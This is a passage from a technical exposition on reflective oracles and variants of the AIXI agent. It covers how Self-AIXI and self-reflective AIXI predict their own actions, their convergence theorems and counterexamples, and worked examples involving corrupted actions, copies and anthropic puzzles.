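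In their example, action 0 earns the agent $20 and action 1 earns it $15. If these outcomes have utilities 1 and 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below 1/2, so the oracle always answers 0 and the agent gets $20.

An agent that ran E and followed its output would take the worse action 37.5% of the time. The oracle turns any difference in value, however small, into a definite choice. If action 1 paid $19.99, E would output 1 with probability 0.49975, and the oracle would still always answer 0. If both actions paid $20, the probability would be exactly 1/2 and the oracle could give any answer, but both actions would be optimal. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the oracle meets its conditions on this query if and only if the agent's action maximizes expected utility.

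E doesn't need the values in advance. It can run the world once with each action and then flip a coin whose bias depends on the two outcomes. For example, suppose action 1 pays $20 or $10 with equal probability, with utilities 1 and 0.5, while action 0 still pays $20. E's coin then gives 1 with probability 0.5 when action 1 pays $20 and 0.25 when it pays $10, which again averages 0.375. When a machine can only estimate the values, as with an infinite future, it can use the earlier procedure for turning estimates into samples.

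This agent makes only one oracle call, so it always halts, and E can safely run a world that contains it. If the agent instead computed its values by simulating such a world, the simulated agent would have to simulate the world too, and the process might never end.

Let r be the probability that the oracle answers 1 in the environment that predicts the agent. E then outputs 1 with probability ((1 − r) − r + 1)/2 = 1 − r. This makes E the liar from the earlier examples, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 1/2, as the best policy requires.

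### Why the policy has to be random

Leike and colleagues use the same construction to prove that every oracle-computable environment has an optimal policy that is also oracle-computable. They add that an optimal deterministic policy always exists, but machines with the oracle typically cannot compute it.

No deterministic policy that a machine can compute is optimal in the following environment, which is adapted from a policy in Wyeth and colleagues. All the machines are numbered, and at step t the environment samples an action from the completion of machine t. It gives reward 1 if the agent acts differently and 0 otherwise. If machine 57 computes the agent's policy, the action sampled at step 57 is the one the agent takes, so the agent gets 0, although the other action would have earned 1.

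An optimal policy that a machine can compute also has a number, but at the step with that number, it plays each action with probability 1/2. The environment can sample from the policy, but that sample is independent of the agent's own random choice.

The same independence explains why Leike and Hutter's argument that no program can implement AIXI does not apply here. In their environment, which rewards the agent only after it deviates from its policy, an agent with the oracle reaches a tie between actions instead of a contradiction. It then chooses randomly, so its action may differ from the one the environment sampled.

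### More than two actions

With more than two actions, the agent compares the second with the first, then the third with the better of those two, and so on, so k actions require k − 1 oracle calls. Suppose actions a, b and c have values 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8. The machine that compares b with a favours b with probability (0.8 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.65, which is above 1/2, so the oracle picks b. In the comparison between c and b, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may pick either, so the agent ends up with b or c.

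The order of comparison can affect how often the agent chooses each of several tied actions. If all three actions tied and the oracle answered each query like a fair coin, the agent would choose a and b each a quarter of the time, and c half the time. The order doesn't affect the agent's expected reward.

With two actions, one could also let the oracle complete a machine that waits for the estimates to separate. At a tie, this machine never outputs anything, and it doesn't matter which action the oracle fills in. But with three actions, if b and c tied for best, the machine would wait forever, and the oracle could assign the missing probability to the worse action a.

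### Closing the loop

We can now put the predictor ξ, the values and the choice of action together:

1. The predictor ξ is oracle-computable and is a full probability distribution, so a machine with the oracle can compute its forecasts to any precision.
2. The value of each action depends on these forecasts through sums, products and maxima, so a machine can compute the values to any precision too.
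3. The agent chooses its action by asking the oracle to compare these values. Its policy is therefore oracle-computable.
4. Suppose the environment is also oracle-computable. A machine that alternates between sampling an action from the policy and a percept from the environment then produces the agent's whole history.
5. This machine is on the list of hypotheses behind ξ. The true joint distribution therefore has some prior weight w > 0, and ξ gives every history at least w times its true probability.

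The policy can depend on ξ even though ξ includes a hypothesis about the policy. The list behind ξ contains every machine with access to the oracle, so it already contains the agent's program before anyone picks it out. The agent's program queries the oracle about ξ, and ξ queries the oracle about the agent's program. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is an oracle that answers both consistently.

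For joint AIXI, the argument fails at the first step, because the programs in M's class can't compute M's forecasts to a known precision.

Wyeth makes this argument for an agent with a single joint predictor. Wyeth and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for Self-AIXI, an agent with separate learned models of its policy and its environment. The original proposal for Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's class of policies contained its own policy, but gave no example of such a class. The policies computable by machines with a reflective oracle form such a class.

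### The copy environment again

In the copy environment, each percept equals the action before it. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this if an adversary picks the actions. With the oracle, we can bound how often the agent's forecasts are badly wrong.

Suppose the true joint process of agent and environment has prior weight 2^(−20). By the earlier bound, the relative entropy between the true forecasts and those of ξ, summed over all time, is at most ln(2^20) = 20 ln 2 in expectation. The sum has a nonnegative term for each action and each percept, so the percept terms alone also sum to at most 20 ln 2 in expectation.

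The correct percept has true probability 1, so if ξ gives it probability f, the term for that percept is ln(1/f). This is more than ln 2 whenever f is below 1/2. If N is the expected number of such steps, then

N · ln 2 ≤ 20 ln 2, so N ≤ 20.

However long the agent runs, the expected number of steps at which it gives the correct percept a probability below 1/2 is at most 20. For probabilities below 0.9, the bound rises to about 132, because each such forecast may add as little as ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, to the log loss.

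The 20 ln 2 also has to cover the agent's errors in predicting its own actions. If those account for 6 ln 2, the expected number of steps with a bad percept forecast is at most 14. The figure of 20 is only illustrative, and the shortest program for the joint process may be much longer because it has to include the agent, with its predictor and its method of choosing actions. Each extra bit raises the bound by one step.

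### Two senses of realizability

Realizability can mean that the hypothesis class contains the true environment, or that it contains the process generating the whole history, including the agent's actions. AIXI in a computable environment satisfies the first condition, but not necessarily the second. Wyeth and Hutter mean the second when they call joint AIXI's situation unrealizable. They contrast it with reflective AIXI, a variant whose hypotheses are environments that may use the reflective oracle. Reflective AIXI's policy is oracle-computable, so they see no reason to treat its actions as if an adversary had chosen them.

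| Agent | Is the environment in the class? | Is the whole history in the class? | What its predictor is guaranteed to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI in a computable environment | Yes | Not in general | The percepts that follow the actions taken |
| Joint AIXI in a computable environment | Yes | Not in general | If normalised, deterministic percepts that follow the actions taken |
| The agent built on ξ in an oracle-computable environment | Yes | Yes | Its own actions and the percepts that follow them |

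The derivation above used the second condition, but a predictor with the oracle needs only the first to learn the copy environment. By the earlier dominance argument, the product of ξ's forecasts for the correct percepts never falls below a fixed weight, whatever the actions are. If that weight is 2^(−20), at most 20 of the forecasts can be below 1/2, and this limits the actual number, not just the expected number.

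Under the second condition, the agent also learns to predict its own actions. Suppose the actions in the copy environment came from a fixed sequence that no machine with the oracle could predict better than a coin flip. ξ would learn that the reward equals the action, but its expected reward would still average about 0.5 per step, even just before a run of a hundred 1s. Kusum extends the theorem about partial rules from the next symbol to events over any fixed number of future symbols, but this would not help, because the copying rule does not determine how often the agent will play 1.

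If the whole history is in the class, the forecasts of actions converge too. Wyeth notes that standard results on the merging of opinions then apply, so ξ's probabilities for the entire future, not only for the next symbol, approach the true ones. An agent that predicts its later actions instead of planning them needs this convergence to estimate its future reward correctly.

### What the guarantee requires

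The environment has to be oracle-computable with the same oracle the agent uses, but it doesn't need to contain an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues show that, for any reflective oracle, the class includes every distribution an ordinary program can compute to any precision. An environment that uses a halting oracle or a different reflective oracle may fall outside the class. The agent's policy would still be oracle-computable, but the history might not have positive prior weight.

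The guarantee also covers only on-policy histories, meaning those the agent's actual policy produces. ξ gives every finite history positive probability, so it always has a forecast for what would follow an action the agent never takes. But the agent never sees the result, so nothing corrects the forecast if it is wrong.

As a result, an agent can predict perfectly and still act badly. Suppose that two hypotheses contain the same policy and agree that action 0 gives a reward of 0.1 at every step. Under the first, which has weight 0.99, taking action 1 even once makes every reward from then on 0. Under the second, which has weight 0.01, it makes every reward from then on 1. Action 1 then has an expected value of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for action 0, so the agent always takes action 0. Both hypotheses make the same correct predictions about everything that happens, so their weights never change.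 If the second is true, the agent gets a tenth of the reward it could have had.

Leike and colleagues call such a prior dogmatic, and use it to show that an agent may never learn to act optimally even if its hypothesis class contains the true environment. In the copy environment, too, an agent whose prior makes action 1 look dangerous may play 0 forever and correctly predict a reward of 0 every time.

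## Planning future actions or predicting them

To value an action, an agent needs some idea of what it will do afterwards. It can plan its later actions and assume that it will carry out the plan, or it can predict them as it predicts percepts. Planning ignores the possibility that something will interfere with the agent's later choices. Prediction allows for this, but the agent may then wrongly expect itself to make a mistake, and never correct that forecast because it avoids every situation that could disprove it.

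### Three decision rules

Let ψ be a mixture that dominates every oracle-computable environment, and let ζ be a mixture that dominates every oracle-computable policy. As before, ξ is a joint predictor that dominates every oracle-computable distribution over whole histories. Suppose that two steps remain after the history h. The agent takes action a and receives percept e with reward r, then takes action a′ and receives percept e′ with reward r′. Three agents value the action a as follows:

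- Reflective AIXI: Σ over e of ψ(e | ha) · [r + max over a′, Σ over e′ of ψ(e′ | haea′) · r′]
- Self-AIXI: Σ over e of ψ(e | ha) · [r + Σ over a′ of ζ(a′ | hae) · Σ over e′ of ψ(e′ | haea′) · r′]
- Self-reflective AIXI: Σ over e of ξ(e | ha) · [r + Σ over a′ of ξ(a′ | hae) · Σ over e′ of ξ(e′ | haea′) · r′]

Reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI and self-reflective AIXI each take the action with the highest value. Reflective AIXI assumes that its next action will be the best one available. The other two average over the actions they expect to take, so they maximize only over the current action. Self-AIXI predicts its actions with a separate model of its policy, while self-reflective AIXI makes all its predictions from one joint distribution.

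*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposed Self-AIXI as an idealised version of a technique from practical machine learning. A game-playing program such as MuZero searches through possible continuations, and its designers train a neural network to predict the moves that the search selects. The network stores some of the search's work so that the program doesn't have to repeat it at every step. Self-AIXI replaces the search entirely with predictions of its own behaviour. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

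Wyeth and colleagues suggest that Self-AIXI also resembles human planning, since people make plans without knowing whether they will follow them.

### The current action as evidence

Like joint AIXI, self-reflective AIXI treats its current action as evidence about the next percept. It also treats that action as evidence about its own later actions. In Self-AIXI, the current action changes the weights of policies but not of environments, so it is evidence only about later actions.

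Suppose an agent can work or rest on each of two days. Resting gives a reward of 0.3 on either day, while working gives 0 on the first day and 1 on the second. The agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses about its policy. Under one, it rests with probability 0.9 each day, and under the other, with probability 0.1.

If Self-AIXI rests on the first day, the lazier policy's weight rises to 0.9, and the agent expects to rest on the second day with probability 0.82. The total expected value of resting is then 0.3 + 0.82 × 0.3 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.726. If it works on the first day, it expects to rest on the second with probability only 0.18, and the total is 0 + 0.18 × 0.3 + 0.82 × 1 = 0.874. Self-AIXI therefore works on the first day. Reflective AIXI plans to work on the second day whatever it does on the first, so it rests on the first and gets 1.3. Self-AIXI will also choose to work on the second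 day, because working then has the higher value. By working on the first day, it therefore gives up 0.3 and only raises its own estimate of how likely it is to work on the second.

Catt and colleagues' published formula for Self-AIXI's values does not update the policy weights on the current action. Under it, the agent would expect to rest on the second day with probability 0.5 whatever it did on the first, and it would rest on the first day. Wyeth and colleagues think this formula is probably not the intended definition. They note that it would make Self-AIXI a kind of one-step causal decision theorist, an agent that considers what its action causes but not what the action reveals.

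### One step or the whole sequence

An evidential agent can also plan ahead, and *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives two natural ways to do so. An action-evidential agent plans all its later actions but treats each one as evidence only about the percepts that come after it. A policy-evidential agent treats its whole plan as evidence from the start. Causal decision theory has only one sequential version, because an agent that does not treat its actions as evidence learns nothing from planning them.

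Wyeth prefers a one-step rule for self-reflective AIXI, arguing that an agent uncertain about its future actions should predict them. The one-step rule differs from both sequential versions in the following example. An agent is either careful or careless, with equal probability. On the first day it can take a sure 0.6, or a gamble that pays 1 if it is careful and 0 if it is careless. Both types are equally likely to gamble. On the second day, working pays 0.2 and resting pays 0. Careful agents work with probability 0.9 and careless ones with probability 0.1.

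| Rule | Value of the sure reward | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| One-step evidential | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Action-evidential | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Policy-evidential | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 |

The one-step agent expects to work on the second day with probability 0.5, which adds 0.1 to both options. An action-evidential agent plans to work and expects the full 0.2, but its plan doesn't change the 0.5 probability it assigns to being careful. A policy-evidential agent treats the plan to work as evidence that it is careful, so it raises this probability to 0.9 and takes the gamble.

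Everitt and colleagues illustrate the same difference with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. Both sequential evidential agents would refuse to pet the kitten, since petting it would be evidence of infection. The policy-evidential agent takes this refusal into account in advance, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent goes to the doctor. A causal agent goes to the doctor and pets the kitten, because petting doesn't cause the infection. Everitt and colleagues consider this the winning choice. Evidential agents do better in the paper's examples where someone predicts the agent's choice and bases the reward on that prediction, so Everitt and colleagues regard neither theory as the final answer.

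### Why joint and separate mixtures dominate each other

Self-AIXI and self-reflective AIXI appear to hold different beliefs, since only the joint predictor ξ has hypotheses that link the nature of the agent to the nature of its world. Wyeth shows that a reflective oracle makes the difference smaller than it looks. Write ψζ for the joint distribution obtained by taking percepts from ψ and actions from ζ. There are positive constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ for which the following inequalities hold on every history:

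| Inequality | Reason |
|---|---|
| ξ ≥ c₁ · ψζ | A machine with the oracle can sample actions from ζ and percepts from ψ, so ψζ is one of the distributions that ξ dominates |
| ψ ≥ c₂ · (product of ξ's percept forecasts) | ξ's percept forecasts form an oracle-computable environment |
| ζ ≥ c₃ · (product of ξ's action forecasts) | ξ's action forecasts form an oracle-computable policy |
| ψζ ≥ c₂ · c₃ · ξ | Multiply the two previous lines and apply the chain rule |

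The first and last lines show that ξ and ψζ dominate each other. If c₁ is 2^(−10), c₂ is 2^(−12) and c₃ is 2^(−8), then on any history ξ's log loss is at most 10 bits higher than ψζ's, and ψζ's is at most 20 bits higher than ξ's. The derivation splits ξ into an environment and a policy that each belong to the corresponding class. This step needs the oracle because ordinary Solomonoff induction does not allow it.

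The second line holds even though ξ treats actions as evidence and ψ treats them as inputs, because an environment only has to give a probability for each percept after each history and action. Suppose that ξ gives reward 1 a probability of 0.65 after left and 0.22 after right, purely because pressing left suggests that the agent lives in a generous world. An environment in which the buttons cause the reward with those probabilities gives identical forecasts. ψ includes this environment, so Self-AIXI can learn to make the same predictions as self-reflective AIXI. Wyeth concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its world, and that self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not.

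### Agreement does not extend to untried actions

Mutual dominance limits how much two predictors can disagree along any single history, but they can still disagree about actions the agent never takes.

Suppose that two predictors are identical except in their forecasts of the reward that follows the agent's first use of action 1. One gives reward 1 a probability of 0.9 and reward 0 a probability of 0.1, and the other reverses these probabilities. Since a history contains at most one such step, the probabilities that the two predictors assign to any history differ by at most a factor of 9, so each dominates the other with constant 1/9. As long as the agent avoids action 1, however, their forecasts of the reward for that action stay as far apart as they were at the start.

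This disagreement can affect what the agent does. If action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5 and only the next reward counts, an agent that uses the first predictor tries action 1 immediately, while one that uses the second never tries it. So the equivalence of ξ and ψζ does not imply that Self-AIXI and self-reflective AIXI behave alike, even in the long run.

### The convergence theorem for Self-AIXI

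Catt and colleagues set out to prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. Their main theorem is that, on histories Self-AIXI produces in any environment in its class, the difference between the best value achievable under ψ and the value of Self-AIXI's policy under ψ goes to 0 in expectation.

The proof first shows that if the policy class contains Self-AIXI's policy, the forecasts of ζ, the agent's model of itself, converge to the agent's actual behaviour on the histories the agent produces. The agent always takes the action with the highest predicted value, so ζ comes to predict that action. The value of following ζ therefore approaches the value of taking the best single action and then following ζ. The remaining gap between these two values is denoted β.

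A small one-step gap does not by itself make a policy good, because the policy might also perform badly later. Let D be the largest average shortfall, at any sufficiently late time, between the best achievable value and the value of following ζ. Let γ be the discount factor, the amount by which each reward counts for less than the one before. The off-policy condition limits the expected shortfall after whichever next action makes it largest: on average, this must be at most (1 + α) times the shortfall after the action that the agent takes. Then

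D ≤ β + γ(1 + α) · D, so D ≤ β / (1 − γ(1 + α)),

provided that γ(1 + α) is below 1. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the shortfall is at most about 0.018. As β goes to 0, so does the bound.

One of the theorem's two assumptions is that the policy class contains the agent's own policy. A reflective oracle guarantees this, but it is hard to arrange without one. Catt and colleagues point out that adding a mixture of environments to its own list leaves the mixture unchanged. Adding Self-AIXI's policy to the list of policies is harder because it changes ζ, and the new ζ may lead the agent to follow a different policy.

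The other assumption is the off-policy condition, which Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy" and Wyeth calls "reasonable off-policy". Catt and colleagues conjecture that it holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that it essentially assumes the conclusion, and Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policy and environment classes. The oracle doesn't help here, because the condition concerns what the agent expects of itself after actions it does not take.

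### Sink or swim

Wyeth shows how the condition can fail with an example suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Staying is worth 0.5, swimming across is worth 1, and sinking is worth 0.

Reflective AIXI plans to swim, so it values jumping in at 1 and jumps. Suppose another agent predicts its later actions instead of planning them, and gives itself only a 0.3 chance of swimming. It then values jumping at 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 and stays. If it were in the water, it would swim, because swimming is worth 1 and not swimming is worth 0. But it never enters the water, so it never learns that its prediction is wrong.

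One might expect the agent to correct this forecast as it learns its own policy. Suppose it starts with three hypotheses about itself:

- With weight 0.5, it never jumps, but would swim if it were in the water. This is its actual policy.
- With weight 0.35, it jumps with probability 0.01 at each step and then sinks.
- With weight 0.15, it jumps with probability 0.01 at each step and then swims.

After a thousand steps on the island, the correct hypothesis has a weight of about 0.99996. But when the agent considers jumping, it predicts its later actions conditional on having jumped. The correct hypothesis gives jumping probability 0, so its weight becomes 0. The other two hypotheses still have weights in the ratio 7 to 3, and the forecast for swimming is still 0.3. The agent therefore evaluates the jump using only hypotheses it had almost ruled out, even though it is almost certain of its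 actual policy.

The off-policy condition fails in this example. After another step on the island, the best achievable value is at most 1 and the agent expects 0.5, so the shortfall is at most 0.5. After a jump, the best achievable value is 1 and the agent expects 0.3, so the shortfall is 0.7. The ratio of the second shortfall to the first is at least 1.4, but with γ = 0.9 the proof needs a ratio below about 1.11.

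An agent that plans its future actions can also get stuck if it has a dogmatic prior about its environment. Wyeth finds getting stuck more jarring when the agent's doubt is about its own choices, because planning would remove that doubt. But an agent that planned this way could not allow for interference with its later actions.

### A claim about self-trust

In July 2025, Wyeth proposed replacing the off-policy condition with a simpler assumption, which is that the agent is nearly certain of both its environment and its own policy. Let μ be the true environment, which Wyeth assumes to be deterministic, and let μπ be the joint distribution that μ and the agent's policy π produce together. The claimed theorem was that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that if

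ξ ≥ (1 − δ) · μπ

on every history, then self-reflective AIXI's policy is within ε of optimal in μ. An agent that chose its current action well and trusted itself to go on doing so would then be nearly optimal overall.

The idea comes from the case where the agent knows μ and π exactly, including what π would do after actions the agent never takes. At every history, the agent picks the best action given its true later behaviour. On the island, it would know that it would swim, so it would value the jump at 1 and take it. More generally, a policy is optimal if no change to a single action, at any history, can improve it. Wyeth expected a small amount of doubt to cause only a small loss.

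Wyeth also argued that this kind of self-trust could last. In a deterministic environment, percepts never count against the true hypothesis, but the agent's random choices between tied actions can. The claim that the agent stays nearly optimal forever therefore also required a single best action at each step.

Wyeth later added a note to the post saying that the theorem is broken, and does not think it is true as stated. The proof expands the value of an action by replacing the agent's later behaviour with the best available actions, one step at a time. This works only if the agent's estimates for those actions are nearly correct, but its estimates for actions outside its policy can be too low.

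The island example shows why a smaller δ does not help. If the hypothesis that describes the agent correctly has weight 1 − δ, and the two hypotheses in which the agent sometimes jumps share the remaining δ, again in the ratio 7 to 3, the assumption holds. But the agent values jumping at 0.3 even if δ is one in a billion, so it stays on the island and gets 0.5 when it could have had about 1. When δ is 0, dividing joint probabilities gives 0/0 for the agent's behaviour after a jump, and only a separate rule for that history can supply the right forecast. For any positive δ, the division gives an answer that comes entirely from the wrong hypotheses.

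### Random exploration

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, change Self-AIXI in a different way, adding random exploration, and no longer need the off-policy condition. With probability τ, the agent picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest predicted value. Kim and Lee prove that if the agent's classes contain its true policy and environment, the agent eventually comes within some ε of optimal, where ε depends on τ.

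Exploration works because the correct hypothesis no longer gives any action probability 0. If there are A actions, the agent takes any given sequence of k actions with probability at least (τ/A)^k. A large error in its forecasts after that sequence would therefore cause an error in its overall forecasts of the future, and those converge to the truth. Kim and Lee show that if the overall error is below β, the average error after k chosen actions is below 2β · (A/τ)^k. With two actions, τ = 0.1 and k = 2, this bound is 800β, so if the overall error is below 0.00001, the average error is below 0.008.

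Kim and Lee then bound the agent's total shortfall by following the better policy for a fixed number of steps and adding up the one-step shortfalls. As the forecasts improve, each one-step shortfall falls to at most about 2τ, so the discounted total is at most 2τ/(1 − γ) in the long run. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.001, that is 0.02. They don't need to assume that the agent has sensible expectations about untried actions, because the agent eventually tries every action that stays available.

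Exploration can also be fatal. With τ = 0.1 and two actions, the agent on the island jumps at random once every 20 steps on average. In the water it swims with probability 0.95 and sinks with probability 0.05. Drowning does not violate long-run optimality, which measures the agent only against the best that is still possible from its current situation. Catt and colleagues deliberately aimed for a weaker guarantee, noting that agents meeting stronger standards of this kind also die with certainty.

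Leike and colleagues had already used randomness to get a similar guarantee for agents that plan. Their agents use Thompson sampling, and because they keep acting on different hypotheses about the environment, they explore enough to learn it.

Kim and Lee's main proposal, an agent called AIQI, predicts the total discounted reward that will follow each action, using the totals that followed earlier actions. It goes further than Self-AIXI by predicting neither percepts nor later actions. The reward totals depend on the agent's later behavior, so AIQI still needs a hypothesis class that contains the consequences of its own policy. Kim and Lee point out that a reflective oracle supplies such a class.

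These results concern agents that explore, and they do not repair Wyeth's theorem about agents that merely trust themselves. No post that Wyeth published up to August 2026 mentions a repair in its title. Wyeth suggests looking for a "cooperative" oracle, a reflective oracle specially chosen from the many that satisfy the definition.

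## Corrupted actions, copies and other agents of equal power

Predicting its own later actions is useful to an agent when something can interfere with them. Wyeth illustrates this with an example suggested by Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans up the site of a nuclear disaster. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave.

### A robot in a radioactive room

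Suppose that at the start of each shift the robot chooses between a corridor and a radioactive room. Cleaning the corridor always gives a reward of 0.5. In the room, cleaning gives 1 and knocking over a drum of waste gives 0. But whatever the robot chooses to do in the room, the radiation causes it to clean with probability 0.4 and to knock over the drum with probability 0.6. The room therefore gives an average reward of 0.4, so the robot should choose the corridor.

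AIXI soon learns, correctly, that cleaning brings a reward of 1 and knocking over the drum brings 0. Since it plans to clean, it values the room at 1 and goes in. It still values the room at 1 after a hundred visits and about sixty spills because, in Wyeth's words, "deliberation crowds out prediction". The spills are in its history, but AIXI treats past actions as inputs, so it does not learn from them what it will do next time.

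Wyeth offers this kind of example as an improvement on one by Nate Soares, in which a box of prizes destroys itself if it detects heat from an agent computing too hard. Wyeth replies that a program approximating AIXI could learn which of its computations destroy the prizes, as long as it controls what its hardware runs. Heat or radiation that changes the program's actions is a harder case.

Self-reflective AIXI predicts its own behaviour in the room. Suppose it gives weight 0.9 to the hypothesis that it cleans there with probability 0.99, and weight 0.1 to the hypothesis that it cleans with probability 0.4. Both hypotheses make entering the room equally likely, so entering is not evidence for either. The agent first values the room at 0.931 and goes in. If it knocks over the drum, the weights become 0.13 and 0.87, the value of the room drops to 0.477, and the agent chooses the corridor.

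In this case the agent is right to stay away, but a 99% reliable robot could also have had a spill on its first visit. It would then avoid the room without finding out that it had been unlucky.

Wyeth's convergence claim excludes this by assumption. Let f be a function that gives the probability of each actual action, depending on the action the agent chose and the history so far. The claim needs two assumptions:

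- The environment, the agent's policy and f are all oracle-computable. The whole corrupted history then belongs to the class that ξ learns over, so ξ's forecasts converge on the histories the robot really produces.
- Whatever the agent chooses, every action keeps at least some fixed probability δ of happening. If δ is 0.01, the robot enters the room at least 100 times in 10,000 shifts on average, so it keeps gathering evidence about what happens there.

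Under these assumptions, the agent's estimate of each action's value converges to the true value, which accounts for the corruption of its later actions. Wyeth admits that the second assumption implicitly provides exploration, which Kim and Lee's agents get from deliberate randomness.

### When the wires are crossed

These values are for the actions the robot carries out, which may differ from the ones it chooses. Suppose pressing left gives 1 and pressing right gives 0.2, but faulty wiring swaps the two choices 99% of the time. Both of Wyeth's assumptions hold. Self-reflective AIXI correctly estimates that pressing left is better, so it chooses left and nearly always presses right. It gets an average of 0.208 per step, when choosing right would have given 0.992.

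Wyeth considers this fairly reasonable, because a decision theory should identify the action we want to take if we have control. That is a fair defence of the agent's preferences, but the robot still loses most of its reward because of a fault it has enough data to detect.

Wyeth describes two kinds of situation in which the problem does not arise. In an "out-of-control" situation, like the radioactive room, the agent's choice has no effect on what it does, so no choice is a mistake. In a "noisy" situation, the chosen action is still the most likely to happen, and the other actions are all equally likely to replace it, so the agent is right to choose the best action.

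Wyeth and Hutter had earlier invented a variant of AIXI that also copes with corrupted actions. Wyeth calls it hardened AIXI, after the radiation hardening of electronics. It ignores the record of the actions it carried out and works out which actions it must have chosen. The first is whatever AIXI chooses on an empty history, the second is whatever AIXI chooses after that first choice and the first percept, and so on. It then acts as AIXI would after this reconstructed history.

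In the reconstructed history, the robot chose to clean on every visit to the room and got a reward of 1 only 40% of the time. Hardened AIXI therefore learns that choosing to clean there is worth 0.4. If the wires are crossed, it can learn that choosing right usually gives a reward of 1.

| Agent | Value it comes to give the radioactive room | Choice with crossed wires |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 1, so it keeps returning | Left |
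| Self-reflective AIXI | 0.4, so it chooses the corridor | Left |
| Hardened AIXI | 0.4, so it chooses the corridor | Right, once it has learned the fault |

This works because the reconstruction turns corruption into a property of the environment. Let μ be the real environment, and let μf be an environment that applies f to each action it receives and then responds as μ would. When f corrupts hardened AIXI's actions in μ, it receives each sequence of percepts with the same probability as ordinary AIXI would in μf without corruption. If f and μ are computable, μf is one of the environments AIXI learns over.

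The reconstruction multiplies the running time by roughly the number of steps so far. It also requires a deterministic policy, because an agent that lets a reflective oracle break ties could not work out afterwards which of two tied actions it had chosen. Hardened AIXI still has no hypothesis in which a computer produces its choices. It can learn only that certain events, such as brain surgery or radiation, come between its choices and their results.

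### Playing against a copy

Two agents that run the same program on the same history face the same decision, so each agent's action is evidence about the other's. Self-reflective AIXI can use this evidence without changing its decision rule, because the copy's action is part of the next percept, and ξ predicts that percept from a history that includes the agent's own action.

Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. The agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses about the policy that both players follow. Under one, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and under the other, with probability 0.1.

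If the agent cooperates, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and the copy cooperates with probability 0.82. If the agent defects, the copy cooperates with probability 0.18. Cooperating is worth 0.82 × 0.7 = 0.574 and defecting 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.3 = 0.426, so the agent cooperates. Reflective AIXI does not treat its action as evidence, so it gives the copy a 0.5 chance of cooperating either way. It values cooperating at 0.35 and defecting at 0.65, so it defects.

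Wyeth has proposed this use of self-reflective AIXI but not studied it, and thinks it would probably need a "cooperative" oracle. One difficulty is that the evidence may change as the agent learns about itself. Suppose the two players have cooperated for so long that the agent puts nearly all its weight on the hypothesis that both always cooperate. That hypothesis assigns probability 0 to defection, so the agent must evaluate defection using the few remaining hypotheses, as it does when it considers jumping off the island.

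If both players switch to defection together under those hypotheses, defecting is worth 0.3 and the agent keeps cooperating. If each player instead slips into defection independently once in a hundred rounds, the copy will probably cooperate even when the agent defects. Defecting is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.993, and the agent defects. So the outcome can depend on hypotheses that the agent has almost ruled out.

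An agent that read its own source code and became certain of its next action would face the same problem. It would never have to divide by zero, because ξ gives every finite history a positive probability, but Wyeth leaves open what happens as an action's probability approaches zero.

### Which observer am I?

In an anthropic puzzle, an agent must work out which of several observers it is. An informal attempt to apply reflective AIXI to such puzzles assumes that a hypothesis must describe both a world and where in that world the agent's percepts come from. Each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight.

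In one puzzle, a machine tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates one man, who has a black beard, in a dark room. On heads it creates two men in separate dark rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white one. Describing the man in the tails world takes one bit for the coin, while describing either man in the heads world takes a second bit for the room. The three possible observers therefore have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and each man gives tails a probability of 1/2. If the light comes on and a man sees that his beard is black, his probability of tails rises to 2/3.

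These answers agree with the self-sampling assumption, under which having more observers does not make a world more likely. The rival self-indication assumption makes worlds with more observers more likely, so its answers are 1/3 and then 1/2. The agreement is only approximate in general, because reflective AIXI gives more weight to observers whose place in the world is easier to describe.

The self-sampling assumption has a well-known odd consequence. Adam and Eve know that if Eve conceives, they will have billions of descendants. A serpent argues that this would make them absurdly early members of their species, so Eve almost certainly will not conceive. Reflective AIXI would not be persuaded, because describing Eve's place in the world takes the same number of bits whether or not she has descendants. If an embrace is worth 1, creating billions of unhappy people is worth −10, and Eve is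 fertile with probability 1/2, the expected value of the embrace is 1 − 5 = −4.

The case is less clear if Eve cannot tell whether she is the first woman or one of the descendants. If she expects to embrace Adam, she is probably a descendant, and one more embrace does no further harm. If she expects not to, describing a world with descendants takes extra bits to explain why the first Eve acted out of character, so she is probably the first and should abstain. Both lines of reasoning are consistent, and the choice of oracle would decide between them. But this argument assumes that the prior penalizes the complexity of the agent's own possible actions, which reflective AIXI's prior probably does not do.

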